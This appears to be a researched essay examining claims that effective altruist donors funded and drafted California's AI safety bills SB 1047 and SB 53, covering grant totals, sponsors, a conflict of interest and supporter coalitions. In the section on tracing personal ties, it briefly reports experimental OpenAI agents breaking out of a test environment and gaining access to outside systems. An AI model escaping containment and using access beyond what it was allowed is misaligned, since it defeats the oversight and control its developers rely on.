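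It also widened the list of causes. The largest item, $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, covers the foundation's giving for every purpose. According to *lukeprog's quick takes*, Open Philanthropy recommended far more grants for global health than for AI. The $330 million for AI risk by 2023 is about 8 per cent of $3.9 billion. The true share in 2026 would be higher, since AI grants had grown since then, but the total is still largely spending on other problems.

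The value of the pledges depends on the future price of shares in AI companies. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile account, valued the OpenAI and Anthropic equity pledged to philanthropy at well over $100 billion if the companies sell shares above their latest valuations. Future major donors can have some influence before they give, because nonprofits may avoid offending them. The pledges could therefore support a warning about the politics of 2027, but they are poor evidence of who paid for campaigns in 2024 and 2025.

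Bull Moose described the $611 million as political giving, but when the New York Post repeated the figure, it wrote that the money had gone to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* criticised the Post's article and compared the original report to a board covered in red string. It also noted that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million. Those connections may explain why the group chose its subject, but the problem with the $43 billion figure is how it was added up.

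### Technical research and policy work

According to Campos and Schiff, Open Philanthropy's money paid for university research, conferences, fellowships and training for young researchers, and helped start new organisations. The field focused mostly on technical research until 2023. After the release of ChatGPT, funders gave much more for policy work.

Open Philanthropy's published list of grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" includes both research and policy work. Among them are $775,000 for a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, $4.1 million in 2025 for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI development, and $441,613 for the Centre for the Governance of AI to bring people into policy work. Only the last of these looks like an attempt to shape policy, and it funds policy careers in general rather than work on a particular bill.

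FAR.AI, a technical research organisation, obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its supporters included Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but also Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. A critic who added up the budgets of all the groups in the network would count the Schmidts' money as effective altruist money.

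Some recipients later worked against what their donors wanted. The clearest case is OpenAI, to which Open Philanthropy gave $30 million, equal to 9 per cent of its AI risk grants up to 2023. Campos and Schiff describe a long dispute within the movement about this grant. Critics say it helped OpenAI speed up AI development. Defenders reply that the company would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some say in how OpenAI handled safety. Judged by its funding in 2017, OpenAI would have seemed part of the effective altruist network, but its co-founder Greg Brockman went on to finance Leading the Future, which Pixel Envy describes as the rival of a political group funded by Anthropic.

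Large sums went to think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, according to a Politico investigation quoted in Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023). RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend the whole $15.5 million at his discretion. Because RAND had a part in the executive order later that year, these grants are a better place to look for donors buying influence over government than the sponsors of the California bills.

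Research and advocacy overlap. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does technical research and also organised the 2023 statement on extinction that the heads of AI companies signed. A published study of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen becomes part of a campaign when a witness cites it at a hearing. Counting research and advocacy grants separately therefore understates what research contributes to a political cause, while combining them greatly overstates how much the donors spent on lobbying.

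### What the sponsors received

CAIS is the best documented of the sponsors' parent organisations. Accounts of its support from Open Philanthropy range from about $10 million to about $15 million. The lower figure is right for the period before SB 1047, because Open Philanthropy's published grants to CAIS had reached a little over $10 million by spring 2023, about ten months before Scott Wiener introduced the bill. The $15 million figure must include later grants or money from other donors.

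| Total that critics or scholars cite | What it counts | CAIS's share at $10 million | CAIS's share at $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $330 million (Campos and Schiff) | Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants by 2023 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| $500 million (Techdirt) | Grants from several effective altruist funders since 2014 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| $883 million (Weiss-Blatt's post) | A second summary of public data | 1.1% | 1.7% |
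| $1,548 million (Weiss-Blatt's post) | The $883 million plus FLI's $665 million | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| $43.7 billion (Bull Moose Project) | All causes, political donations and pledges | 0.02% | 0.03% |

The 3 per cent in the top row is the fairest comparison because both figures describe the same donor at about the same date. Even this exaggerates what Open Philanthropy spent on SB 1047, because its grants went to the research nonprofit, while the separate CAIS Action Fund sponsored the bill. But the Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) and can keep its donors private, so a list of grants to its parent may omit some funding.

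Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt that Open Philanthropy had supplied over 90 per cent of CAIS's funds. She gave no year or total, and such figures go out of date quickly, as hers for Musk's share of FLI did. If the figure is roughly right, CAIS depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, though the grants it received were a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending. As with Horizon's fellows, Open Philanthropy could then have influenced CAIS without giving it instructions.

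The Stanford Review reports that Encode, which sponsored both bills, has publicly disclosed financial support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and FLI. It gives no amounts, so this link to effective altruist donors doesn't show whether Encode depended on them. Economic Security California Action works on much besides AI, so a grant from one of these donors might have paid for something else. The grants to CAIS are less relevant to SB 53, because the Secure AI Project had replaced the Action Fund as a sponsor.

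Even if these donors had given $15 million, a deliberately high guess, to each of the four sponsoring organisations or its parent, the total would be $60 million. That is 12 per cent of Weiss-Blatt's first total and 4 per cent of her largest, so at least seven-eighths of the money that critics cite would have gone elsewhere.

A small share of a large budget can still pay for an effective campaign. Lobbying a state legislature costs much less than running a research laboratory, and a few full-time staff can do a great deal in Sacramento. A critic making this argument would do better to compare the sponsors' spending on each bill with its opponents' spending than to cite the totals.

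### Tracing people instead of money

Some critics trace effective altruist connections through friendships, past jobs and memberships. In an elaborate example from October 2026, the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, argued that effective altruists had planned a campaign around that year's events in AI. A national debate had followed that summer after experimental OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and gained access to outside systems. Some 1,300 employees of AI companies then signed Pacing the Frontier, a letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. The article is connected to the earlier fights over state bills through Encode, which had helped organise the letter.

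A personal tie is useful evidence of funding if it led to a payment that the people concerned received before they acted. Several of the Review's links meet at least part of this test. Encode took money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and FLI. Coefficient Giving is one of the largest donors to Redwood Research, which helped investigate the OpenAI incident. These are ordinary funding links of the kind Weiss-Blatt counted. They show that the groups shared donors, but not whether any donor asked for the letter or the investigation.

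Tallinn was one of FLI's five co-founders, all of whom Weiss-Blatt listed in her Techdirt article. The Review mistakenly wrote that he had founded both of Encode's supporters and still led them, which made it seem that one man was behind both.

Other links fail because of the timing or direction of the payments. The letter's other organiser was Guidelight AI Standards. The Review connected one of its leaders, Page Hedley, to Bankman-Fried through Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund. But Hedley was a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025, well after FTX collapsed, and the Review cites no payment from Longview to Guidelight. The article includes Hedley's colleague Steven Adler because he gave money to a political action committee that Anthropic indirectly funds. His donation shows which politicians he wanted to help, but not that anyone paid him.

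The Review also linked Adler to effective altruism through his past work at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder, Jason Crawford, it called a "fellow effective altruist". That label is at best misleading, because Crawford is better known as an advocate of progress studies, a movement for faster scientific and industrial growth, and has written about his differences with effective altruists.

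Many of the remaining links show only that people know each other. The Review mentions that several people have accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, which anyone can join, and even whom one researcher used to date. A more substantial chain begins with Beth Barnes, who founded METR, the organisation that investigated the incident with Redwood. METR started inside the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, once shared a home with Amodei. Campos and Schiff confirm their professional ties: Christiano and Amodei wrote an influential paper together, and each led OpenAI's safety team for a time. Since Amodei runs OpenAI's main rival, a reader of METR's investigation might well want to know about the connection and check the findings carefully, although OpenAI had itself disclosed the incident.

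Chains of this length can connect almost anyone in Silicon Valley. By The Stanford Review's method, the newspaper itself is two steps away from the movement it was investigating. Peter Thiel co-founded the Review as a student and, according to Campos and Schiff, was later the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was among the first to warn of human extinction from AI.

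The article also noted that Anthropic ranked as the largest contributor to Representative Jay Obernolte and the second largest to Representative Ted Lieu, who both introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such rankings normally combine donations from a company's employees and its political action committee. But Obernolte was also behind the proposed freeze on state laws, and Bull Moose's report says the effective altruists' nonprofits oppose federal preemption of this kind of state law.

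The Review's best evidence of planning concerns Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his departure on X. His X account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts shared the announcement within 15 minutes, including those of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Some of them probably knew in advance. People who resign in protest often arrange an interview first and alert sympathetic friends, so this is weak evidence of a plot, but it does show that the publicity was not spontaneous. The Review does not identify anyone who paid for the publicity.

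## Who wrote SB 1047, and did its sponsors stand to gain from it?

Donors to AI safety groups could influence SB 1047 most directly through its wording, because the CAIS Action Fund helped write the bill. In the summer of 2024, Pirate Wires, an online magazine about technology and politics, published two articles criticizing CAIS's role in the bill. One reported that Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, had co-founded a company that might profit from the bill. In the other, the policy researcher Dean Ball argued that CAIS had drafted the bill "in all but name" and that effective altruists had been cultivating the bill's author, Scott Wiener, for years. The sponsors supplied much of the technical content, but Wiener sought them out and, by his account and theirs, kept control of the text. Hendrycks had a potential conflict of interest, and six days after the report his company announced that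 he would give up his stake.

### How Wiener came to the subject

Wiener represents San Francisco, where many AI companies have their offices. On a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he said that people he trusted, including AI company employees and start-up founders, had asked him to talk about AI safety. He went to dinners and salons where guests worried that the public was relying on the companies' voluntary promises. He told Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, that the issue had come to him "organically".

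Some of the people who reached Wiener were close to the effective altruism movement. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten has many readers in the movement, supported the bill. He recalled that someone had asked his former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, and that she worked out her pitch in the car. A few months later she heard that the senator had taken it to heart. If this is right, the movement helped interest Wiener in AI through conversation, before any sponsor was involved. Neither man's account mentions a lobbyist or a payment at this stage.

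In an earlier Lawfare interview, Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024), Wiener said he began his work around the start of 2023. That September he published an "intent bill", an outline of what a legislator is planning. He says he texted the link to venture capitalists and technology executives, including some he expected to dislike it, and that "you could hear a pin drop". He says he also sent a draft of the full bill, before introducing it, to several people who later opposed it, and that some of them told him it looked reasonable. Wiener would not name them, so nobody can check this claim. But the outline was public, and anyone who followed the legislature had about five months to object before the full bill appeared.

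### What the sponsors contributed

In May 2024, Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel of the CAIS Action Fund, described his group's part in the bill on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Examining SB 1047, California's Proposed AI Legislation*. CAIS had been getting inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener, and created the Action Fund partly in response, because US law limits how much a charity such as CAIS can lobby. Calvin said that Wiener published his outline and then asked the Action Fund and the other two sponsors to help flesh it out. Pirate Wires later added a note from Calvin to its own report, clarifying that Wiener first contacted CAIS, CAIS then set up the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor the bill.

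None of these accounts includes the date of Wiener's first contact with CAIS. If it came before September 2023, CAIS may also have influenced the outline, which Wiener describes as largely consistent with the bill that followed.

In August 2024 Calvin told 80,000 Hours, a podcast with roots in effective altruism, that the sponsors had put "additional technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions. He added that some legislators leave the details to staff and outside groups, but that Wiener was "very deeply in the details". On The Cognitive Revolution he had said that Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions about what went into the bill.

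Other evidence supports the claim that outsiders did much of the writing. Goldman (2024) wrote in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks had played "a big role in drafting" the bill. Senator Scott Wiener also described SB 1047 in his statement on the veto as "crafted by some of the leading AI minds on the planet".

The bill also served the aims of sponsors other than CAIS. Besides the safety rules, SB 1047 would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics, start-ups and community groups. Alexander credits the idea to Economic Security California Action, which he calls a generic progressive nonprofit, and he supposes that somebody made a deal to combine its wishes with those of the AI safety groups. Wiener's office named all three sponsors in its February 2024 announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure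 Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. The statement there from Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, fits Alexander's account. She praised CalCompute and complained that "a handful of corporate actors" dominated the AI market, but did not mention catastrophes. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice, said it was "incredible to see youth input embedded in this landmark bill".

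### Who asked for the amendments

According to Wiener, the bill attracted little attention for its first three months. Then several accelerationists with large followings attacked it on X, and he began to change it substantially. Developers of open-source models worried about the requirement that they be able to shut down their models, because they can't shut down copies running on other people's computers. Wiener amended the bill to limit this requirement to copies still in the developer's possession. He also made companies that substantially modified someone else's open model responsible for the result.

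In July 2024 Anthropic asked for another set of changes, including dropping the Frontier Model Division, the new state office that would have received developers' reports. Wiener told Frazier in the 2024 interview, "I am not wedded to that". The division was cut from the bill in August. Calvin attributed this to Anthropic's doubts that California could hire enough technical talent for a new regulator, and to the state's large budget deficit, which had the appropriations committee looking for savings. Anthropic also asked for a narrower definition of critical harm that would avoid conflict with federal law on national security, and Wiener said he was open to that. Calvin estimated that the company got "a good fraction" of what it wanted.

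Critics who were not seeking a compromise were less impressed by the amendments. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor who had given Senator Scott Wiener feedback, told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that the changes had not answered the concerns of people in technology. Daniel Jeffries, the head of an AI start-up, said he had read every version and that "the essence of the bill remains the same". Both spoke in July, before the last amendments. The bill also lost votes as it became milder. The state Senate passed it by 32 to 1 in May and approved the amended version by 29 to 9 at the end of August, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Wiener's office.

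The amendments show that companies and open-source developers could change the text, which would be odd if CAIS had controlled it. They are weaker evidence that Wiener was independent of his sponsors. Calvin had said in May that he would strongly defend the bill's general structure but was open to changing the details, and that is roughly what happened. The safety plan, the outside audit and the developer's liability for catastrophes all survived. Nobody has described Wiener making an amendment that the sponsors opposed.

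### How often outside groups write California bills

A large share of California's laws begin with a sponsor, an outside person or organisation that writes a bill and finds a legislator to carry it. In *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022), the political scientist Mary Kroeger examined legislative staff's analyses of bills from 1993 to 2014 and found sponsors behind 40 per cent of the bills introduced and more than 60 per cent of those that became law.

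The San Jose Mercury News had published similar figures in 2010. According to an excerpt in the Columbia Journalism Review, outside interests sponsored more than 1,800 bills in the 2007–08 session, about 39 per cent of the total, and 60 per cent of those that became law. In the next session, they sponsored almost 40 per cent of the bills introduced and half of those that became law.

Later figures are lower, probably because legislators disclosed less. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, found that 716 of 4,800 bills (15 per cent) had a named sponsor. A legislator's chief of staff told its reporter that offices had learned from the newspaper's coverage to name fewer sponsors. Wiener's office was more open about SB 1047, naming its sponsors on the day he introduced it.

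Sponsored bills also become law more often. In the 2013–14 session, 67 per cent of bills with a listed sponsor became law, compared with 43 per cent of all bills, according to KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law*. Kroeger found that the advantage remained when she compared sponsored bills with otherwise similar bills without sponsors. This may be partly because groups choose bills that are likely to pass, but sponsors also provide help that a legislator's small staff cannot.

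So CAIS did nothing unusual for Sacramento, but the Mercury News objected to the usual practice, complaining that the legislator who carries a sponsored bill "has to do little more than show up and vote". That criticism applies less to SB 1047 than to most sponsored bills, because Wiener published an outline under his own name and, by Calvin's account, then looked for sponsors. Kroeger also found that legislators rely less on groups' bills as they gain experience, and Wiener was experienced, having written California's net neutrality law in 2018.

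### Ball's argument

Dean Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented think tank at George Mason University, when he wrote about Wiener for Pirate Wires in August 2024. He had been a guest on the podcast episode in which Calvin explained how the bill came about, and had argued there that a central regulator was the wrong way to govern a technology with as many uses as electricity. He argued that agencies should deal with AI in their own fields.

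Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* tried to explain why Wiener, a politician with national ambitions, would anger the technology industry. It attributed his stance to the California legislature's view of itself as the country's technology regulator, in place of a paralysed Congress, and to the "longstanding influence" of effective altruists over him. As evidence of that influence, Ball cited the drafting of the bill, the nearly $10 million in grants that CAIS had received from Open Philanthropy, and Wiener's earlier work on housing.

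Ball was close to the truth about who drafted the bill. "In all but name" describes the technical sections fairly well, given what Calvin, Goldman and Wiener have said. But Ball cited no draft or email showing who wrote which clause, and the phrase does not account for CalCompute or the changes companies obtained. One of his own examples also suggests that CAIS did not simply get the law it wanted. He wrote that earlier in 2024 CAIS had proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10²³ operations, but the threshold in SB 1047 was a thousand times higher. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that many people in AI safety wanted stronger measures, such as licences for developers or government testing, and the bill contained neither.

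The housing argument begins with Wiener's support, since at least 2018, for the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which campaigns for cities to allow more homes. Ball, citing Wikipedia, called Open Philanthropy the movement's first institutional funder. By his figures, it had given YIMBY groups about $5 million, including $500,000 to the nonprofit California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored SB 10, a Wiener housing bill that became law in 2021. Ball concluded that lines of communication between Wiener and effective altruists had been open for years.

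This shows that Open Philanthropy funded a group that worked with Wiener on housing, but not that anyone from Open Philanthropy spoke to him about AI. Ball did not describe a meeting or message about AI, and a foundation can fund housing advocates because it wants cheaper housing. Alexander's story about the car journey is better evidence of the movement's influence than anything in Ball's article, and it has nothing to do with housing grants. The grants also don't adequately explain why Wiener persisted when so much of the technology industry opposed him. He told Frazier and Rozenshtein in 2025 that the fight had been "exceptionally painful" and that he had lost supporters over it, although he believed the public was on his side.

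Ball also called Sacramento an "ideological monoculture" in which legislators heard only one side. He contrasted it with Washington, where the Senate invited more than 150 people with varied opinions to a series of forums on AI. The contrast is partly fair, because three groups that favoured the bill helped to write it, and Wiener held nothing like the Senate's forums before he introduced it. But Wiener says he asked investors and executives for comments while the bill was still an outline, and Ng confirmed that Wiener had listened to him, even if little came of it.

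Ball's last charge was that people who help write a law are well placed to get jobs enforcing it. He gave no example of a sponsor who sought such a job. The Frontier Model Division would have been an obvious place for one, but its removal from the bill made sponsors less likely to get enforcement jobs.

After the veto, Ball wrote about the same people much more warmly. In an essay quoted by Alexander, Ball called the AI safety movement "a long-term friend" of anyone who hopes for good from technology. He suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, and urged the movement not to join unions and campaigners against misinformation in a broad alliance against AI. Alexander doubted that a weaker bill would win over any opponents, since the concessions in SB 1047 had won over so few.

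In this case Ball was the better forecaster. By September 2025 he had served as an AI policy adviser in the Trump White House, and he told Zeff that SB 53, the narrower bill that followed, was a "victory for reasonable voices". Anthropic endorsed that bill, and Meta called it a step in the right direction. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 53 and SB 1047, so Ball evidently did not think their involvement discredited a bill. He seems to have objected to SB 1047 mainly because of what it would do.

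### The Gray Swan episode

Hendrycks was an AI safety researcher and the director of CAIS. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing and securing AI models. Gray Swan had worked without publicity while the bill went through the legislature, and it announced its public launch on 16 July 2024.

Pirate Wires published its report, *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024), that week. The copy on its main site is dated 19 July (Pirate Wires, 2024), the Friday of launch week, which fits everything in the text. Another copy is dated 19 June, which must be a mistake, because the article mentions testimony that Hendrycks gave on 2 July and places the launch "on Tuesday".

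The accusation rested on the bill's requirement that developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year. Brandon Gorrell argued that Gray Swan's first products, Shade and Cygnet, could serve the market created by this requirement, and that customers and regulators might prefer a company whose co-founder, Hendrycks, had helped write the law. He added that Hendrycks would gain power over the industry if Gray Swan's tools became the standard way to show that a model was safe. Gray Swan had already won a contract of about £129,000 from the British government to measure safeguards and offensive cyber capabilities.

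Hendrycks had begun to answer these suspicions on X before the article came out. He wrote that the bill's audits would be like an accounting firm's, checking whether a developer had done what it promised but not judging the quality of its tests. He said that Gray Swan did not intend to offer such audits and that, as an adviser, he took no part in any work of that kind. Gorrell found this "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". He argued that an auditor would need test results, which a tool like Shade could produce. He also noted that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as a co-founder and "Chief Strategy Advisor", which sounds more senior than adviser.

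Pirate Wires corrected one detail that had made the conflict look worse. Its first version said that the proposed Frontier Model Division could designate the auditors. The bill did not give the division that power and only allowed third parties to do the audits, so even a friendly division could not have steered business to Gray Swan in this way.

On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) replied that it took no position on SB 1047, would never be "an AI compliance auditing company", and did not depend on the bill for its business. It also said that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity.

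Gray Swan most firmly denied the part of the accusation about audits, which was the weaker part. SB 1047 also required developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and they might have bought Gray Swan's tools to do this, whoever did the audit. But the direct market would have been tiny. 80,000 Hours pointed out in August 2024 that the bill did not yet apply to any existing model. Gray Swan said it was building products for AI developers of every size, most of whom the bill would never have covered.

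Still, Hendrycks should have dealt with the problem sooner. When he testified for the bill, two weeks before Gray Swan launched, he held a stake in the company, which few legislators can have known about. They had good reason to want to know, whether or not the bill would have made him richer. Pirate Wires deserves credit for its report, which got him to divest within a week.

The episode is much weaker evidence that he supported the bill for money. Someone hoping to profit from SB 1047 would have had little reason to give up his shares while the bill was still likely to pass. In November 2024 Hendrycks told Goldman that he had no equity in the companies he advised, and that he earned $1 a year from Elon Musk's xAI and $12 a year from Scale AI, which prepares training data. Alexander at first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in equity because of the dispute, then corrected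 this in a footnote. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was equity in xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down.

Opponents of the bill had financial interests too. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that the bill would do great harm to open-source AI. An account that Alexander quotes noted that she had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, and that Fortune did not mention this. Her financial interest in the bill's fate was about as indirect as Hendrycks's had been. The start-up proves no more about her sincerity than Gray Swan does about his, but her readers had as much reason to want to know about it.

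### How Wiener and the sponsors answered

In 2025, either Rozenshtein or Frazier told Wiener that critics of the bill had accused him of holding "cloak and dagger" meetings with one side of the debate. Wiener replied that there had been "a ton of conspiracy-brain", especially on X, and that his office had been "hyper transparent", though he admitted that no legislative process is perfect. He had responded in 2024 to a different charge, that large companies had designed the bill to shut out competitors. He said Google and Meta were opposing the bill, which would be "an odd thing" for them to do if the charge were true.

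CAIS defended both its role and the bill. Calvin said that the sponsors gave advice on the drafting but Wiener made the decisions. Hendrycks in turn questioned the opponents' motives, telling Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content".

Encode Justice faced ridicule from Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who responded to a list of supporters with ties to effective altruism by writing, "EA just doing EA things." Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, told Goldman that the scale of the opposition had surprised him because his group tried to choose "super-reasonable issues". Olle said the veto showed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Gandhi and Olle were defending the bill and did not discuss their own donors, so their statements do little to settle the claims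 about funding.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought that the rules should depend on how people used a model, and that regulation needed a firmer basis in evidence. His reasons did not include the charge that a network of donors had manufactured support for the bill, the sponsors' part in drafting it, or Hendrycks's shares.

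Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. Alexander doubted that anyone wanted stricter rules for small models, since opponents had spent months demanding that the bill leave small developers alone. The most charitable reading he had heard was that Newsom wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves. That would do little to stop a terrorist from modifying a powerful model to make a weapon, since a terrorist is unlikely to obey California's rules on use.

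Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he did not give, and supporters of the bill soon suggested some. Alexander pointed to Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall in 2021 and had apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Ball had predicted in August that the bill's supporters would blame a defeat on "shadowy billionaires". Alexander's inference has the same gap as Ball's argument about housing. Each writer assumed that a politician took a position on AI because a donor had paid for something the politician cared about several years earlier.

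Li helped lead the working group whose report became the basis for SB 53. Wiener said two of the group's members had opposed SB 1047 and one had been more sympathetic. In September 2025, while waiting for Newsom to sign or veto SB 53, Wiener told Zeff that Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 had been "very comprehensive and thoughtful".

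## Did the bills have support outside the funded groups?

Both California bills had support outside the funded groups, and SB 53 had much more of it than SB 1047. In June 2024 most of SB 1047's registered supporters were AI safety groups and little-known companies. By September 2025 unions, child-safety campaigners, privacy groups and the University of California were backing SB 53. SB 1047 also had opponents outside the industry, notably California Democrats in Congress. In 2026 polls, most American voters said they were worried about AI, but they ranked it only 22nd among the issues they cared about.

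### Who registered support

When a California legislative committee analyses a bill, its staff list the organisations that have sent in a position. The lists don't show who funds an organisation, how many members it has, or whether somebody asked it to write. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*, lists 39 supporters. Its 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, lists 56 names, but three of them are for Encode, which leaves 54 organisations.

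| Kind of supporter | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups known to have received money from effective altruist donors, or to have funded a sponsor | 4 | 3 |
| Other groups that work mainly on AI safety | 10 | 12 |
| Companies, investors and other groups whose ties are unclear | 21 | 22 |
| Unions, universities and campaign groups with other main concerns | 4 | 17 |
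| Total | 39 | 54 |

The four groups in the first row for SB 1047 are Encode Justice, FAR AI, Redwood Research and the CAIS Action Fund, which is included because its parent received grants. For SB 53 they are Encode, Redwood and the Future of Life Institute, one of Encode's funders. The second row contains groups such as MIT AI Alignment and the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains researchers. Effective altruist donors supply most of the money in these groups' field, so a sceptical reader should probably count the groups with the first row. Together the two rows make up 36 per cent of SB 1047's supporters and 28 per cent of SB 53's.

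The bottom row is based on what the organisations do, not on an audit of their accounts. Unions get most of their money from members' dues, and none of these organisations exists to warn about AI. One of them could still have received a grant from one of the donors.

Excluding AI safety groups and those with unclear ties, SB 1047 had only four supporters: the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) in California, the Latino Community Foundation, the California network of the progressive campaign group Indivisible, and Chapman University. On the evidence of June 2024, critics who said the bill had a narrow base were largely right.

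Most of the 21 supporters with unclear ties were start-ups and small investment firms. Some of their founders may have belonged to the effective altruism movement, but they could also have had commercial reasons to like the bill, such as cheaper computing, that had nothing to do with extinction. The March version would have made the operators of large computing clusters, and the developers of the biggest models, publish their prices and treat customers alike. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) quotes a letter from Economic Security California Action in support of this clause. The group wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power and large models, which put independent start-ups at a disadvantage.

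Many of the names may also come from a single letter. The Assembly committee quotes a joint statement by a coalition of "labs, startups, and other entities", including The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy. If one organiser collected the signatures, the list overstates how many companies wrote independently.

In April the Senate committee counted 41 supporters and described them as "a host of tech companies and labor organizations", though only one was a labour organisation, the ironworkers' district council. By June the list of supporters no longer included the ironworkers, the Future of Life Institute and three others, while SEIU, the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University had joined. The five missing groups may still have supported the bill and simply not written to the second committee. The ironworkers and the Future of Life Institute supported SB 53 a year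 later.

Two more groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. Both campaign for civil liberties and often oppose technology companies over surveillance. Their conditional support suggests that the bill interested people outside the AI safety field.

The same tests also raise doubts about the opposition to the bill. The June list has 19 organisations opposed and two more opposed unless amended, and all 21 represent businesses. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote on behalf of a coalition of trade associations. The opponents included the California Land Title Association, the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance and the Flasher Barricade Association, none of which had an obvious stake in models costing $100 million to train. Trade associations often add their names to one another's letters, much as the start-ups on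 the other side seem to have done, so both lists are better evidence of organising than of public opinion.

### How the coalition grew for SB 53

The 17 broader organisations behind SB 53 came from several parts of California politics. Three were labour groups: SEIU, the ironworkers and the California Federation of Labor Unions, to which most of the state's large unions belong. Five campaigned for children or parents, including Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Two worked to protect girls from abuse and exploitation. Five others, including Oakland Privacy and the Center for Digital Democracy, worked on privacy or the power of technology companies. The remaining two were Indivisible and the University of California.

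After the veto of SB 1047, Dean Ball had advised the AI safety movement against a broad alliance of this kind. As sponsors, Encode and its partners presumably approached many of these groups, but being asked doesn't make a group's support fake. A union with its own members, staff and lobbyists can refuse a request from a small youth organisation, and it risks its standing with legislators if it backs a foolish bill.

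Some supporters also stood to gain from parts of SB 53 unrelated to catastrophes, such as CalCompute, the public computing cluster carried over from SB 1047. A consortium of 14 people would plan it, with three seats for labour organisations and four for universities, other research institutions and national laboratories. The consortium was to place the cluster within the University of California if possible. It also had to consider in its report how CalCompute could give priority to existing public employees, many of whom SEIU represents. The university and the unions therefore had other reasons to support SB 53, which makes it harder to call them a front for effective altruist donors but also makes their support weak evidence that they feared an AI disaster.

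Anthropic is harder to classify because it has old personal ties to Open Philanthropy but supported SB 53 as a company the law would bind. In its letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. It warned that without a law, competition might lead companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. It also criticised SB 1047 for its "prescriptive technical mandates". A company gives up little by supporting rules it already obeys, and it may gain if they restrain a rival. The letter is evidence that a large developer could accept the bill, but not that the public was demanding one.

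Registered opposition fell from 21 organisations to nine, and four of those said amendments could satisfy them. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after late changes to the text. The remaining objections were mostly about details, such as the size of penalties, trade secrets, and how soon companies had to report incidents.

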